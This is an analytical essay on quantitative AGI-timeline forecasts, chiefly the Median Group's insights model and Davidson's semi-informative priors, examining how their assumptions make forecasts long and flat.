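Some people still think no forecast can do better than assuming a constant rate. In 2025, a commenter in an online debate about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, criticised its forecast for relying on numbers chosen by intuition. The commenter thought AGI was not yet an engineering problem because theoretical insights were still missing. Since no trend could predict when these would arrive, the commenter argued, nothing would improve on an exponential, memoryless forecast. The commenter admitted that the belief in missing insights was also an intuitive judgement.

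The argument is partly right. A trend in what models can do today doesn't reveal when someone will think of a new idea, and the scenario's defenders agreed that simple extrapolation would not be enough. But a memoryless forecast needs a known rate, and the commenter argued that very little is known. Fallenstein and Mennen's derivation shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the rate should not have a memoryless forecast, because each year without success is evidence that the rate is low.

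The forecaster also has to choose a rate of discovery. The record of solved conjectures would put the median date for a single missing insight at 2142, while Russell's count of past breakthroughs implies a median wait of two to four years for the next one. Both rates come from periods when people did nearly all of the searching.

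## The Median Group's model of accumulating insights

The Median Group, a non-profit that studies global catastrophic risks, measured the rate of discovery in AI itself, whereas AI Impacts took its rate from mathematics. The group listed the field's past breakthroughs, which it called insights, and counted how quickly they had accumulated. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the group formed in early 2018 and included two former MIRI researchers. That year Jessica Taylor, Jack Gallagher and Baeo Maltinsky published the model as an interactive web page, and the group later released a revised version.

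### How the model works

Epoch AI, which reviewed the model along with other AI forecasts, describes a method that comes down to four steps:

1. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI. Each had to be at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997 that can hold on to information over long sequences, such as sentences.
2. It counted how many insights researchers had found by each year and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945.
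3. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or uses a Pareto distribution instead.
4. Extending the line until the count reaches the necessary total gives the date.

Suppose researchers found n insights in the 75 years from 1945 to 2020, or one every 75/n years on average. If these are a fraction f of the total needed, the total is n/f, and n/f − n are still missing. At the same pace, finding them would take 75 × (1/f − 1) years.

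| Fraction found by 2020 | Years left | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2028 |
| 80% | 19 | 2039 |
| 50% | 75 | 2095 |
| 25% | 225 | 2245 |
| 10% | 675 | 2695 |
| 5% | 1,425 | 3445 |

The number of insights, n, drops out of the formula. Lists of 40 and 400 insights give the same date if both grew steadily from 1945. The date therefore depends on the user's guess, and the historical work serves only to show that the pace was steady.

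The formula also assumes that the count was zero in 1945, although some of the ideas behind AI, such as Boole's logic, are much older. If a fifth of the insights on a list predated 1945, researchers would have found only four-fifths of them in those 75 years, and every wait in the table would be a quarter longer.

### Hanson's formula with a different clock

Hanson's formula, 20/f − 20, is the same as 20 × (1/f − 1). The Median Group replaced his twenty years with the time since 1945, and replaced his experts' estimates of how far the field had come with a count of insights. Hanson's experts had watched the twenty years they were judging, but hardly anyone who used the Median Group's model had worked in AI since the 1940s.

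The formula also works backwards, so it can turn any forecast date into the fraction of insights that researchers must have found by 2020.

| Forecast | Date | Implied fraction found by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 89% |
| 2016 survey, fraction question | 2056 | 68% |
| Average of Ford's 18 interviewees | 2099 | 49% |
| Brooks | 2200 | 29% |
| Median of Hanson's sample | 2392 | 17% |

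If insights accumulate at a constant rate, the gap of more than 360 years between Kurzweil's forecast and that of Hanson's experts depends on whether AI had 89% or 17% of the ideas it needed, and nobody has a way to measure that share.

Russell guessed that a dozen or 20 breakthroughs had been found and five or ten remained. That puts the share already found between 55% and 80%, in the upper half of the table. If the count of years starts in 1945, the last breakthrough would arrive between about 2039 and 2083, slightly later than if it starts in 1956.

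In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson listed "what percentage of the way are we" among the difficult questions that make a forecast depend heavily on judgement. He tried to work out what a forecaster should believe before answering it. The Median Group's model needs an answer to produce a date, though the user can give a range of fractions instead of a single one.

### The Pareto version

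A user who does not want to guess the fraction can assume that the total number of necessary insights follows a Pareto distribution. If insights accumulate linearly from 1945, the date of human-level AI also follows a Pareto distribution. Under this model, Epoch AI puts the chance of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2060, and the median date is after 3000.

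A Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.25 roughly reproduces these figures. If the exponent is α, the chance of still waiting x years after 2020 is (75/(75 + x))^α. I calculated the last two columns of the table, using the best-fitting exponent and the exponent of 1 that Fallenstein and Mennen derived from Laplace's rule.

| | Epoch AI | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 4% | 3% | 12% |
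| Chance by 2050 | 8% | 8% | 29% |
| Chance by 2100 | 15% | 17% | 52% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2060 | 2059 | 2028 |
| Median | After 3000 | 3145 | 2095 |

The fit cannot be exact, partly because Epoch AI filled gaps in the published forecasts by fitting a smooth curve of a different kind.

An exponent of 0.25 is extremely pessimistic. It gives a 56% chance that researchers had found less than a tenth of the necessary insights by 2020, and a 32% chance that they had found less than 1%. The median total is 16 times the number already found, which means about 6% progress. Even Hanson's typical expert, whose answer implies about 17% progress, was more optimistic.

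The median after 3000 therefore depends mostly on the exponent and little on the record of insights. With the same straight line and an exponent of 1, the median is 2095, more than a thousand years earlier. With an exponent of 0.25, each doubling of the number of insights has about a 16% chance of being enough if the earlier doublings were not. Spreading the probability evenly over the doublings in McCarthy's range of five to 500 years gives each about 15%.

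Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how likely each of five forecasting models was to have the right assumptions and method. The insights model got an average weight of 0.03, tied with a model of when people could copy a human brain and below the other three. Six of the eight gave it 0.02 or less, including two who gave it zero, and the highest weight was 0.15. At that average weight, it adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the combined chance of AGI by 2050.

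The low weight seems fair for the Pareto version, but the straight line on its own deserves a closer look because it is the part based on data.

### Who decides what counts

Whether an idea seems as significant as the LSTM depends on when the two are compared. Few people used LSTMs in the early 2000s. By the mid-2010s, much of the best speech recognition and machine translation used them, and soon afterwards the transformer replaced them in most work on language. The Median Group chose the LSTM as its standard in 2018, close to the height of its fame.

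New ideas are even harder to rank. In October 2024 Jack Gallagher, presumably the model's co-author, bet that within a year most people would have stopped using Adam, the usual method for adjusting a neural network during training. Taylor scored the bet as partly correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. A newer method called Muon had become popular, and the developers of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, had used it. Gallagher had expected researchers to improve Muon more than they did. Even someone who follows training methods closely can misjudge one year ahead, so it's hard to say whether Muon belongs on a list with the LSTM.

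An accelerating field can look steady if major insights take time to be recognised. Suppose researchers found 10 major insights in the first 25 years, 20 in the next 25 and 40 in the last 25. If the people compiling the list recognised all of the first group, half of the second and a quarter of the third, they would list 10 from each period, and progress would look linear. Now suppose the 70 real insights were half of what human-level AI needed. Extrapolating the linear trend would put the rest 75 years away, but researchers would find them in about 23 years if the true acceleration continued.

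Hindsight can also distort the count in the other direction, making the early decades look emptier than they were, because people remember the ideas that led to today's methods and forget good ideas from abandoned approaches. Hanson tried to avoid this by asking about subfields as people had conceived them twenty years earlier. But a list of important insights almost has to start from the present, because people judge an idea's importance by what came of it.

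It is also unclear what total the fraction refers to. The group described the model as calculating the time to reach "the cumulation of all AI research", a much more demanding target than human-level AI. If AI research will eventually produce 200 major insights and human-level AI needs only 120, the first 100 are 50% of the larger total and 83% of the smaller one. The remaining wait would be 75 years for all of AI research and 15 years for human-level AI.

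The number of insights needed may not be fixed. Language models, for example, learned to program without the discovery Brooks had expected. One new insight can make several others unnecessary, which the straight line does not account for.

### Whether the line stays straight

Epoch AI points out that the straight line would be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if more money and people speed up discovery.

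Research effort and the difficulty of finding insights probably grew together. The number of AI researchers grew enormously after 1945, so a steady pace means that each insight took more work than the one before. If the number of researchers doubled every ten years, it grew about 180-fold from 1945 to 2020, and an insight in 2020 took about 180 times as much work as one in 1945. The pace stayed steady only because the growth in effort happened to offset the growth in difficulty.

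Suppose researchers had found half of the insights by 2020. The wait for the rest depends on which kind of growth continues:

- If both continue, the line stays straight and the wait is 75 years.
- If the number of researchers keeps doubling every ten years but insights stop getting harder, it is about 26 years.
- If insights keep getting harder at the same rate but the number of researchers stops growing, it is about 2,600 years.

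These are illustrations, since nobody knows how fast either kind of growth was. They show that a good fit to the past is not enough to justify extending the line for centuries, as a low fraction requires. The field cannot keep doubling its workforce or increasing its computing power for 675 years.

I think the shorter wait is more likely than the longer one over the next few decades. AI now does part of the research, and companies can add AI researchers much faster than universities can train human ones. Insights could still become harder to find, which would cancel some of the gain.

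### Why the group left out computing power

The Median Group defined insights as advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended". Bigger computers can also help AI solve harder problems, and the group wanted to measure the contribution of ideas separately. It also argued that computing power is expensive and finite, and that allocating it carefully would not be enough to keep AI advancing without a radical improvement in computers themselves.

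The group's argument is good for the very long run, because computing power cannot grow at its past rate for centuries. Xu later made a similar argument against Hanson. It is much less convincing over a decade or two. By estimates available in 2026, the computing power used in a large training run had grown up to a thousandfold since GPT-3, without any radical change in how computers work.

Leaving out computing power also makes the fraction hard to define, because the number of ideas needed for human-level AI depends on how much computing is available. Evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error, while a programmer with a 1970s computer would need a great deal of insight. The fraction found can rise without any new discovery, because bigger computers make some of the missing ideas unnecessary. If they did so for a quarter of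 them, a 75-year wait would fall to about 56 years.

Kaplan's account of the Claude models somewhat supports the Median Group's view, because he credits most of the recent gains to better algorithms. But finding those algorithms also took computing power, so algorithms and computing power are harder to separate in practice than in the group's definition.

The group considered computing power in its other work on AI. *Timeline of AI safety* notes that this work included a rough estimate of whether reinforcement learning could train an AGI, which the group made after hearing a scenario in which AGI arrived that way in the near future. The result depended partly on how much harder real life is than Go, which AlphaGo had mastered, and that was hard to estimate. This approach therefore also relies on an uncertain guess, about difficulty instead of the fraction of insights found.

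### What has happened since

If insights accumulate in a straight line, a user who thought that in 2020 AI had half of the insights it needed to reach human level would have to say that it had 55% by the end of 2026, and a user who started at 10% would now be at 11%. AI's abilities have clearly grown much faster than that.

The model's defenders could reply in two ways. Researchers may have had most of the necessary insights before 2020, including the transformer (2017), in which case the right fraction was high and the model would have given an early date. Or human-level AI may still need so many insights that recent progress has supplied only a small share of them, as Russell and Brooks think. Both replies are consistent with the straight line, which is very hard to test because a user can explain almost any result by changing the fraction.

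Taylor remained sceptical of short forecasts after publishing the model. In 2019 she argued that money and politics encouraged people to predict that AGI was near. One critic agreed that companies were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. He also warned against treating other people's bad reasons for predicting an early date as evidence for a late one.

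In 2023 she predicted that by 2025 AI might solve a puzzle that required a sequence of 20 words in which certain words appeared two or three times in a row, but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marked the prediction false and wrote that she had "underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models".

Most of the other predictions about 2025 that Taylor scored had instead overestimated AI. She noted that the sample was biased, because people who make bold public predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. One person had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which Taylor also marked as false.

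The reasoning models that surprised Taylor only partly fit the Median Group's definition of an insight. Training models to reason at length was a new way to get better results from a given network. But reasoning models also use far more computing power per question than earlier models, and the group had deliberately excluded improvements that come from using more computing power.

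## Tom Davidson's forecast from decades of unsuccessful research

The Median Group's model produces a date only after someone guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. In March 2021 Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried to avoid that guess. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what probability this person could reasonably assign in 2021 to AGI arriving by a given date.

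Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He focused on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 because Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson's central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

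Davidson's model is the most careful of the arrival models, because he tested how much each assumption changed the answer. He wrote it as attention was turning to computing power, the year after GPT-3 and the draft of his colleague Cotra's forecast came out. He also used growth in computing, but only as one of three ways to measure effort.

### Laplace's rule in numbers

Davidson treated each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI and did not. Laplace's rule, which Fallenstein and Mennen had also used, gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. There were 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of getting through 2036 without AGI was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

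Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied from 1956, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts far too high is still too high after 64 years of failure. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's own summary, compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, which leaves out the knowledge that most buildings last for years.

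### The first-trial probability

He fixed the rule by replacing the 2 with a number m, so that the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + m). He called the chance on the first trial, 1/m, the first-trial probability. It reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. With one trial per year, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

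To choose the number, Davidson used four reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Two cases: the agricultural and industrial revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
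| Other transformative technologies that fields were working on in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' record of solved conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The list of successful technologies includes nuclear weapons, which physicists built by 1945 although they had not known of the strong nuclear force in 1930. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, Davidson's cautious estimate assumed only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives a 1/300 chance in the first year.

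Davidson assumed that the chance of another great transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress is now much faster than in ancient times, he gets a yearly chance of about 1/130 on cautious assumptions. The two past transformations took place within about 10,000 years, which alone would seem to imply a much smaller yearly chance.

Davidson put the first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, mistakenly gives this probability as 4%, which is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

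### The case of 1/300

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of no AGI through 2036 was 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

The 64 failures had surprisingly little effect, since a forecaster who ignored them and kept the yearly chance at 1/300 would have got 5.2%. Davidson concluded that the long record of failure is not a good reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. Anyone who gave it a 1% chance by 2036 must have had another reason, such as believing from the start that the job would take many centuries. The failures lower optimistic forecasts much more. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would give 28% by 2036 if the forecaster ignored the failures, and 12% after counting them.

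The starting year matters less. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.2%. But progress in ancient times was very slow, so Davidson also weighted each year by its technological progress. All the years before 1956 then amounted to 139 trials, and the answer was 3.1%.

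In this version of the model, the median date for AGI is 2383, within ten years of the median from Hanson's survey. Davidson did not ask anyone how far AI had come, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### Counting researchers and computing power

An isolated person who is told how much effort is going into AI should expect more progress if the field is growing fast. Davidson therefore tried counting one trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 1%.

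He justified the percentage with a standard economic model of research, in which technology improves at the rate δ × L × A^φ. L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later progress. If φ is below 1, as the history of twentieth-century research suggests, A grows as a fixed power of all the research done so far. Each 1% increase in total research then raises A by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumed that each 1% increase had the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

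To link this to calendar years, he assumed that a research field normally grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and counted each year of such growth as one of the old trials. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, or roughly 2.5 trials a year. That gives 159 failed trials by 2020 and about 40 more by 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

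Davidson measured computing power by the largest amount used to train any one system. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given image-recognition score 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half doublings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he counted one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. On this basis, the growth from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3 in 2020 amounts to about 190 failed trials. AGI would then have a 7% chance of arriving by 2036 if that year's largest training run cost $100 million, and about a 12% chance if it cost $100 billion.

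He also based forecasts on comparisons with biology. One version gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10^24 FLOP. Another puts the even chance at 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. The evolution version gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2036, about 17% against 12%, although it assumes that AGI needs far more computing. This is because it starts counting failures only when a training run matches two weeks of a brain's activity, and training runs had passed that point so recently that hardly any failures counted against AGI.

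| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036. The central figure for computing averages several methods, with half the weight on a recent starting point.

### If AGI needs several steps

Russell and others who listed missing breakthroughs thought AI lacked several things. Davidson modelled this by giving each missing step its own unknown difficulty and assuming that human-level AI required every step.

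Suppose AGI requires two independent steps, and the chance of AGI within 100 years of 1956 stays at about 25%. Each step must then have about a 50% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance that both steps are complete is (64/163)², or 15%, by 2020 and (80/179)², or 20%, by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for a single step and 6.9% for 100 steps.

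Requiring more steps raises the model's probability of AGI by 2036. Several steps make success in the 1950s and 1960s very unlikely, and since the 100-year chance is fixed, that probability moves to later decades. The model includes no information about how many steps researchers have already finished, except that at least one is missing. Davidson got similar results when the steps had to come in order.

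The forecast depends heavily on how many steps remain. Davidson illustrated this by applying Laplace's rule separately to each step still missing after 64 years.

| Steps still missing | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Davidson kept the number of missing steps out of his main forecast because including it would have meant judging how far AI had come. The table depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If researchers had finished 997 of 1,000 steps, the last three would still count in the model as unrelated hard problems. Language models have since progressed broadly, which makes independence look doubtful.

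### Weighing the models against each other

Davidson combined several models. He gave each one a starting weight, then adjusted the weights according to how well each model had predicted 64 years without AGI. He also included the possibility that AGI can never be built.

The adjustment lowers forecasts more when the first-trial probability is higher. A forecaster might start with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on the calendar-year model. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that model gave an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, so the weight on impossibility rises only to 23%. With 1/10, the model gave only a 12% chance of no AGI by 2020, so the weight on impossibility rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 18% to 6%.

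| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of counting | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Weight on years, research and computing | 50%, 30%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
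| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the starting weights by intuition and published an online tool so that readers could enter their own.

### Objections and Davidson's replies

The choice of reference classes is the easiest part of the forecast to criticize. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would have produced a much lower estimate. Davidson replied that the model can account for the differences between these goals and AGI, since people have pursued them for far longer and most experts think AGI is possible. He argued that several weak comparisons are better than none. That is reasonable, but it means the 8% largely reflects his own judgement. He also chose 1/300 knowing that AGI had not arrived, and has since accepted that this may have made his range too low.

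Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. A commenter in the online discussion *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the whole approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear-cut event that can have a sensible probability.

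Davidson did not think research was literally a series of trials. He pointed out that one can drop the trials and read the model as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He expected any other reasonable distribution with the same inputs to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admitted his argument for this was not conclusive.

The most serious objection is that the forecast leaves out what AI can do. Davidson did this deliberately, to give people a starting point they could adjust. In 2021 he thought the most obvious adjustment was downwards, because AI was still far from human level at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he doubted this would change within a few years. A forecaster who used this evidence to rule out AGI through 2025 would have to lower the 8% to 4.6%. Surveys of experts and Cotra's work on computing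 power supported an upward adjustment.

### The 8% from late 2026

Davidson's later work relies much more on how AI is built. In June 2021 he published a report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. In 2023 he published a model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, based on spending, hardware and algorithms. His 2026 article on algorithms that help only at large scale is part of the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development.

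Davidson was right that AGI would not arrive by 2025. His framework counts the years since 2020 as more failed trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per year, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

This is stranger when the trials are increases in computing power. In Davidson's central case, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 20,000 times as much computing as GPT-3. If the largest runs of 2026 used a thousand times as much, as one estimate suggests, developers covered about 70% of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, in the first six of the sixteen years. The growth raised the forecast when it was still expected, but now lowers it, because each increase that did not produce AGI counts as a failed trial.

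Davidson's framework counts anything short of AGI as a failure, so it treats a system that solves a Millennium Prize problem the same as an expert system from the 1980s. Scientific research was one of his examples of what AI could not do, and AI now does a good deal of it in mathematics and programming. The evidence he expected to lower his starting point now raises it, probably by a lot, though his method cannot determine how much.

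## Why these methods gave long, flat distributions

Davidson's central estimate gave an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100. Most other forecasts based on missing ideas were also long, meaning that the median date was far away. For separate reasons, many were also flat, with the probability spread over so many decades that no single decade held much of it.

The table compares the main forecasts. The survey dates are from AI Impacts and the Median Group's date is from Epoch AI.

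| Forecast | What it counts | Clock | Assumed rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1977 | Einsteins, as a joke | Calendar years | None | 5 to 500 years |
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | Share of the distance to human level | The past twenty years | Typically 5% in twenty years | 2392 |
| Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013 | Years without success | Calendar years since the field began | Unknown | A clear view of the remaining work by about 2073 |
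| 2016 survey | Share of the distance to human level | Each respondent's career | Differs by respondent | 2056 |
| Solved conjectures | Years each conjecture stayed open | Calendar years | 6% a decade | Median of 117 years for one idea |
| Median Group, 2018 | Insights as important as the LSTM | Calendar years since 1945 | Constant | After 3000, in the Pareto version |
| Russell's guess, about 2021 | Conceptual breakthroughs | Calendar years since 1956 | One every three to five and a half years | Last breakthrough between 2037 and 2075 |
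| Davidson, 2021 | Failed trials | Years, research or computing power | Unknown, starting near 1 in 300 per trial | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |

Only Davidson used anything besides calendar time to measure progress.

### How a forecast becomes flat

Counting breakthroughs alone does not make a forecast flat. If human-level AI needs six more breakthroughs, and researchers find one every five years on average, at random times, the median wait for the sixth is 28 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 16 and 46 years. About a third of the probability falls in a single decade, 20 to 30 years away. A long wait for one breakthrough tends to offset a short wait for another, so the total stays fairly close to its average of 30 years.

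The forecast spreads out over more years when the forecaster does not know how fast breakthroughs come or how many are missing. The table shows the number of years until the chance of success reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| What the forecaster knows | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six are missing, and one comes every five years | 16 | 28 | 46 |
| Six are missing, and researchers found twelve in the past 60 years | 14 | 27 | 50 |
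| Two, six or 18 are missing, all equally likely, and one comes every five years | 5 | 29 | 100 |
| Nobody has succeeded in 60 years, and the rate is unknown | 7 | 60 | 540 |

In the second row, the forecaster starts by treating every rate of discovery as equally likely, then learns about the twelve breakthroughs of the past 60 years, which leave little doubt about the rate. If researchers found one breakthrough every 15 years on average, the chance of twelve or more in 60 years would be about one in a thousand. The forecast is therefore almost as narrow as when the forecaster knows the rate exactly.

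Uncertainty about the number of missing breakthroughs widens the forecast much more. If 2, 6 and 18 are equally likely, the median barely moves, but the gap between the 10% and 90% dates grows from 30 years to 95.

The last row is Fallenstein and Mennen's model with an exponent of 1. The range is wide because the forecaster has no successes to estimate the rate from. Sixty years of failure rule out very high rates but put almost no limit on how low the rate could be.

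Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast and Davidson's were flat because both treated success as a single event that had never happened. The Median Group could estimate a rate from past successes, but it did not know how many insights AGI needed in total. When a user chose a Pareto distribution for that total, the forecast was also flat. Hanson's formula produces a single date, but his experts' answers for subfields still short of human level ranged from under 0.5% to 20%, which put human level from 80 to nearly 4,000 years away.

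People who named dates directly gave much narrower forecasts. AI Impacts' list of older surveys includes one from 2013 in which 29 leading AI researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates were 9, 27 and 62 years away, not far from the example with six breakthroughs. The researchers answered as if they knew roughly how much work remained, although nobody knew that.

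### How a forecast becomes long

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much research people do. When the number of researchers and the power of their computers keep growing, each decade contains more attempts than the last. The effect on a forecast follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the total effort that AGI needs follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α. If total effort grows k-fold from today's level, the chance that AGI still has not arrived is k^(−α).
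2. If researchers have worked for 75 years and put in the same effort every year, total effort after x more years is (75 + x)/75 times today's. The waiting time then has a Pareto distribution too, with its heavy tail.
3. If total effort instead grows at a rate g, it is e^(gx) times today's after x years, and the chance of no AGI by then is e^(−αgx).
4. This is an exponential waiting time with a constant hazard rate of α × g, so the heavy tail has gone.

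With α = 0.25, the exponent that roughly reproduces the Median Group's Pareto forecast, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time total effort is 16 times today's. That takes 1,125 more years if yearly effort stays constant, but only 28 if total effort grows by 10% a year. A 10% growth rate is reasonable for the recent past, since the number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year when Davidson made his forecast.

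| Research effort | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 39 years | 1,125 years | 750,000 years |
| Total grows by 10% a year | 4 years | 28 years | 92 years |
| Total grows by 10% a year for 20 years, then yearly effort stays level | 4 years | 32 years | 13,500 years |

The forecaster is equally ignorant in all three rows. The rows differ only in the growth of research, and that difference moves the median by more than a thousand years.

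The last row shows that the 90% date depends heavily on sustained growth. At 10% a year, total effort would have to grow 10,000-fold over 92 years. If growth stops after twenty years, the median moves only from 28 years to 32, but the 90% date becomes millennia later. A forecaster who expects the AI boom to end can therefore reasonably give a very long tail, but not a median after 3000.

Even if the steady pace of insights in the Median Group's model already reflects growing research effort, that pace would continue for 1,125 more years only if effort kept growing. At 10% a year, effort would grow about 10^49-fold, an absurd total like the one Xu found behind Hanson's forecast.

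### Requiring every item at once

A forecaster can also get a very low chance of AGI by listing everything it needs and multiplying the chances of each item. The clearest example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. The paper, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest on the chance of AGI by 2043, put that chance at 0.4%. The contest's judges put it between about 10% and 45%.

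"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (2023) set a higher bar than human-level AI. By 2043, AI had to be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at large scale and for less than $25 an hour. The paper estimated the chance of each step toward this on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
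| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
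| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%. They thought the method could go wrong by ignoring alternative routes to AGI, or by failing to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, but they denied making either mistake. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and they had raised their estimate for building chip factories because a world close to AGI would build them much faster.

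People can easily underestimate how much one success should raise the chance of the next. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is easy, with each of five steps having a 90% chance of success. Otherwise it is hard, and each step has a 30% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 48% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 2.5%. But the chance that all five succeed is 18%, because each success is evidence that AGI is easy. After four successes, the fifth step has an 88% chance.

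Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate gives none of the five technical steps more than a 60% chance, even assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Similar reasoning would overstate the difficulty of a list like Russell's or Marcus's, since large language models supplied several of the missing abilities together.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability, 16%, to AGI becoming cheap enough to run. They guessed that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's estimate. They also thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years. If they had given this step an 80% chance, their total would have been 2%.

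The cost of running AI has since come to seem much less of an obstacle, at least for some work. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research found that AI models complete METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. That share has stayed roughly the same as the tasks have become longer. The figure covers only tasks the models can already do, so it does not show what AI that could do every job would cost.

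### The case for a flat forecast

A flat forecast can honestly reflect a forecaster's ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument for this in a 2017 essay. He wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning that no event short of AGI itself would convince everyone that it was close.

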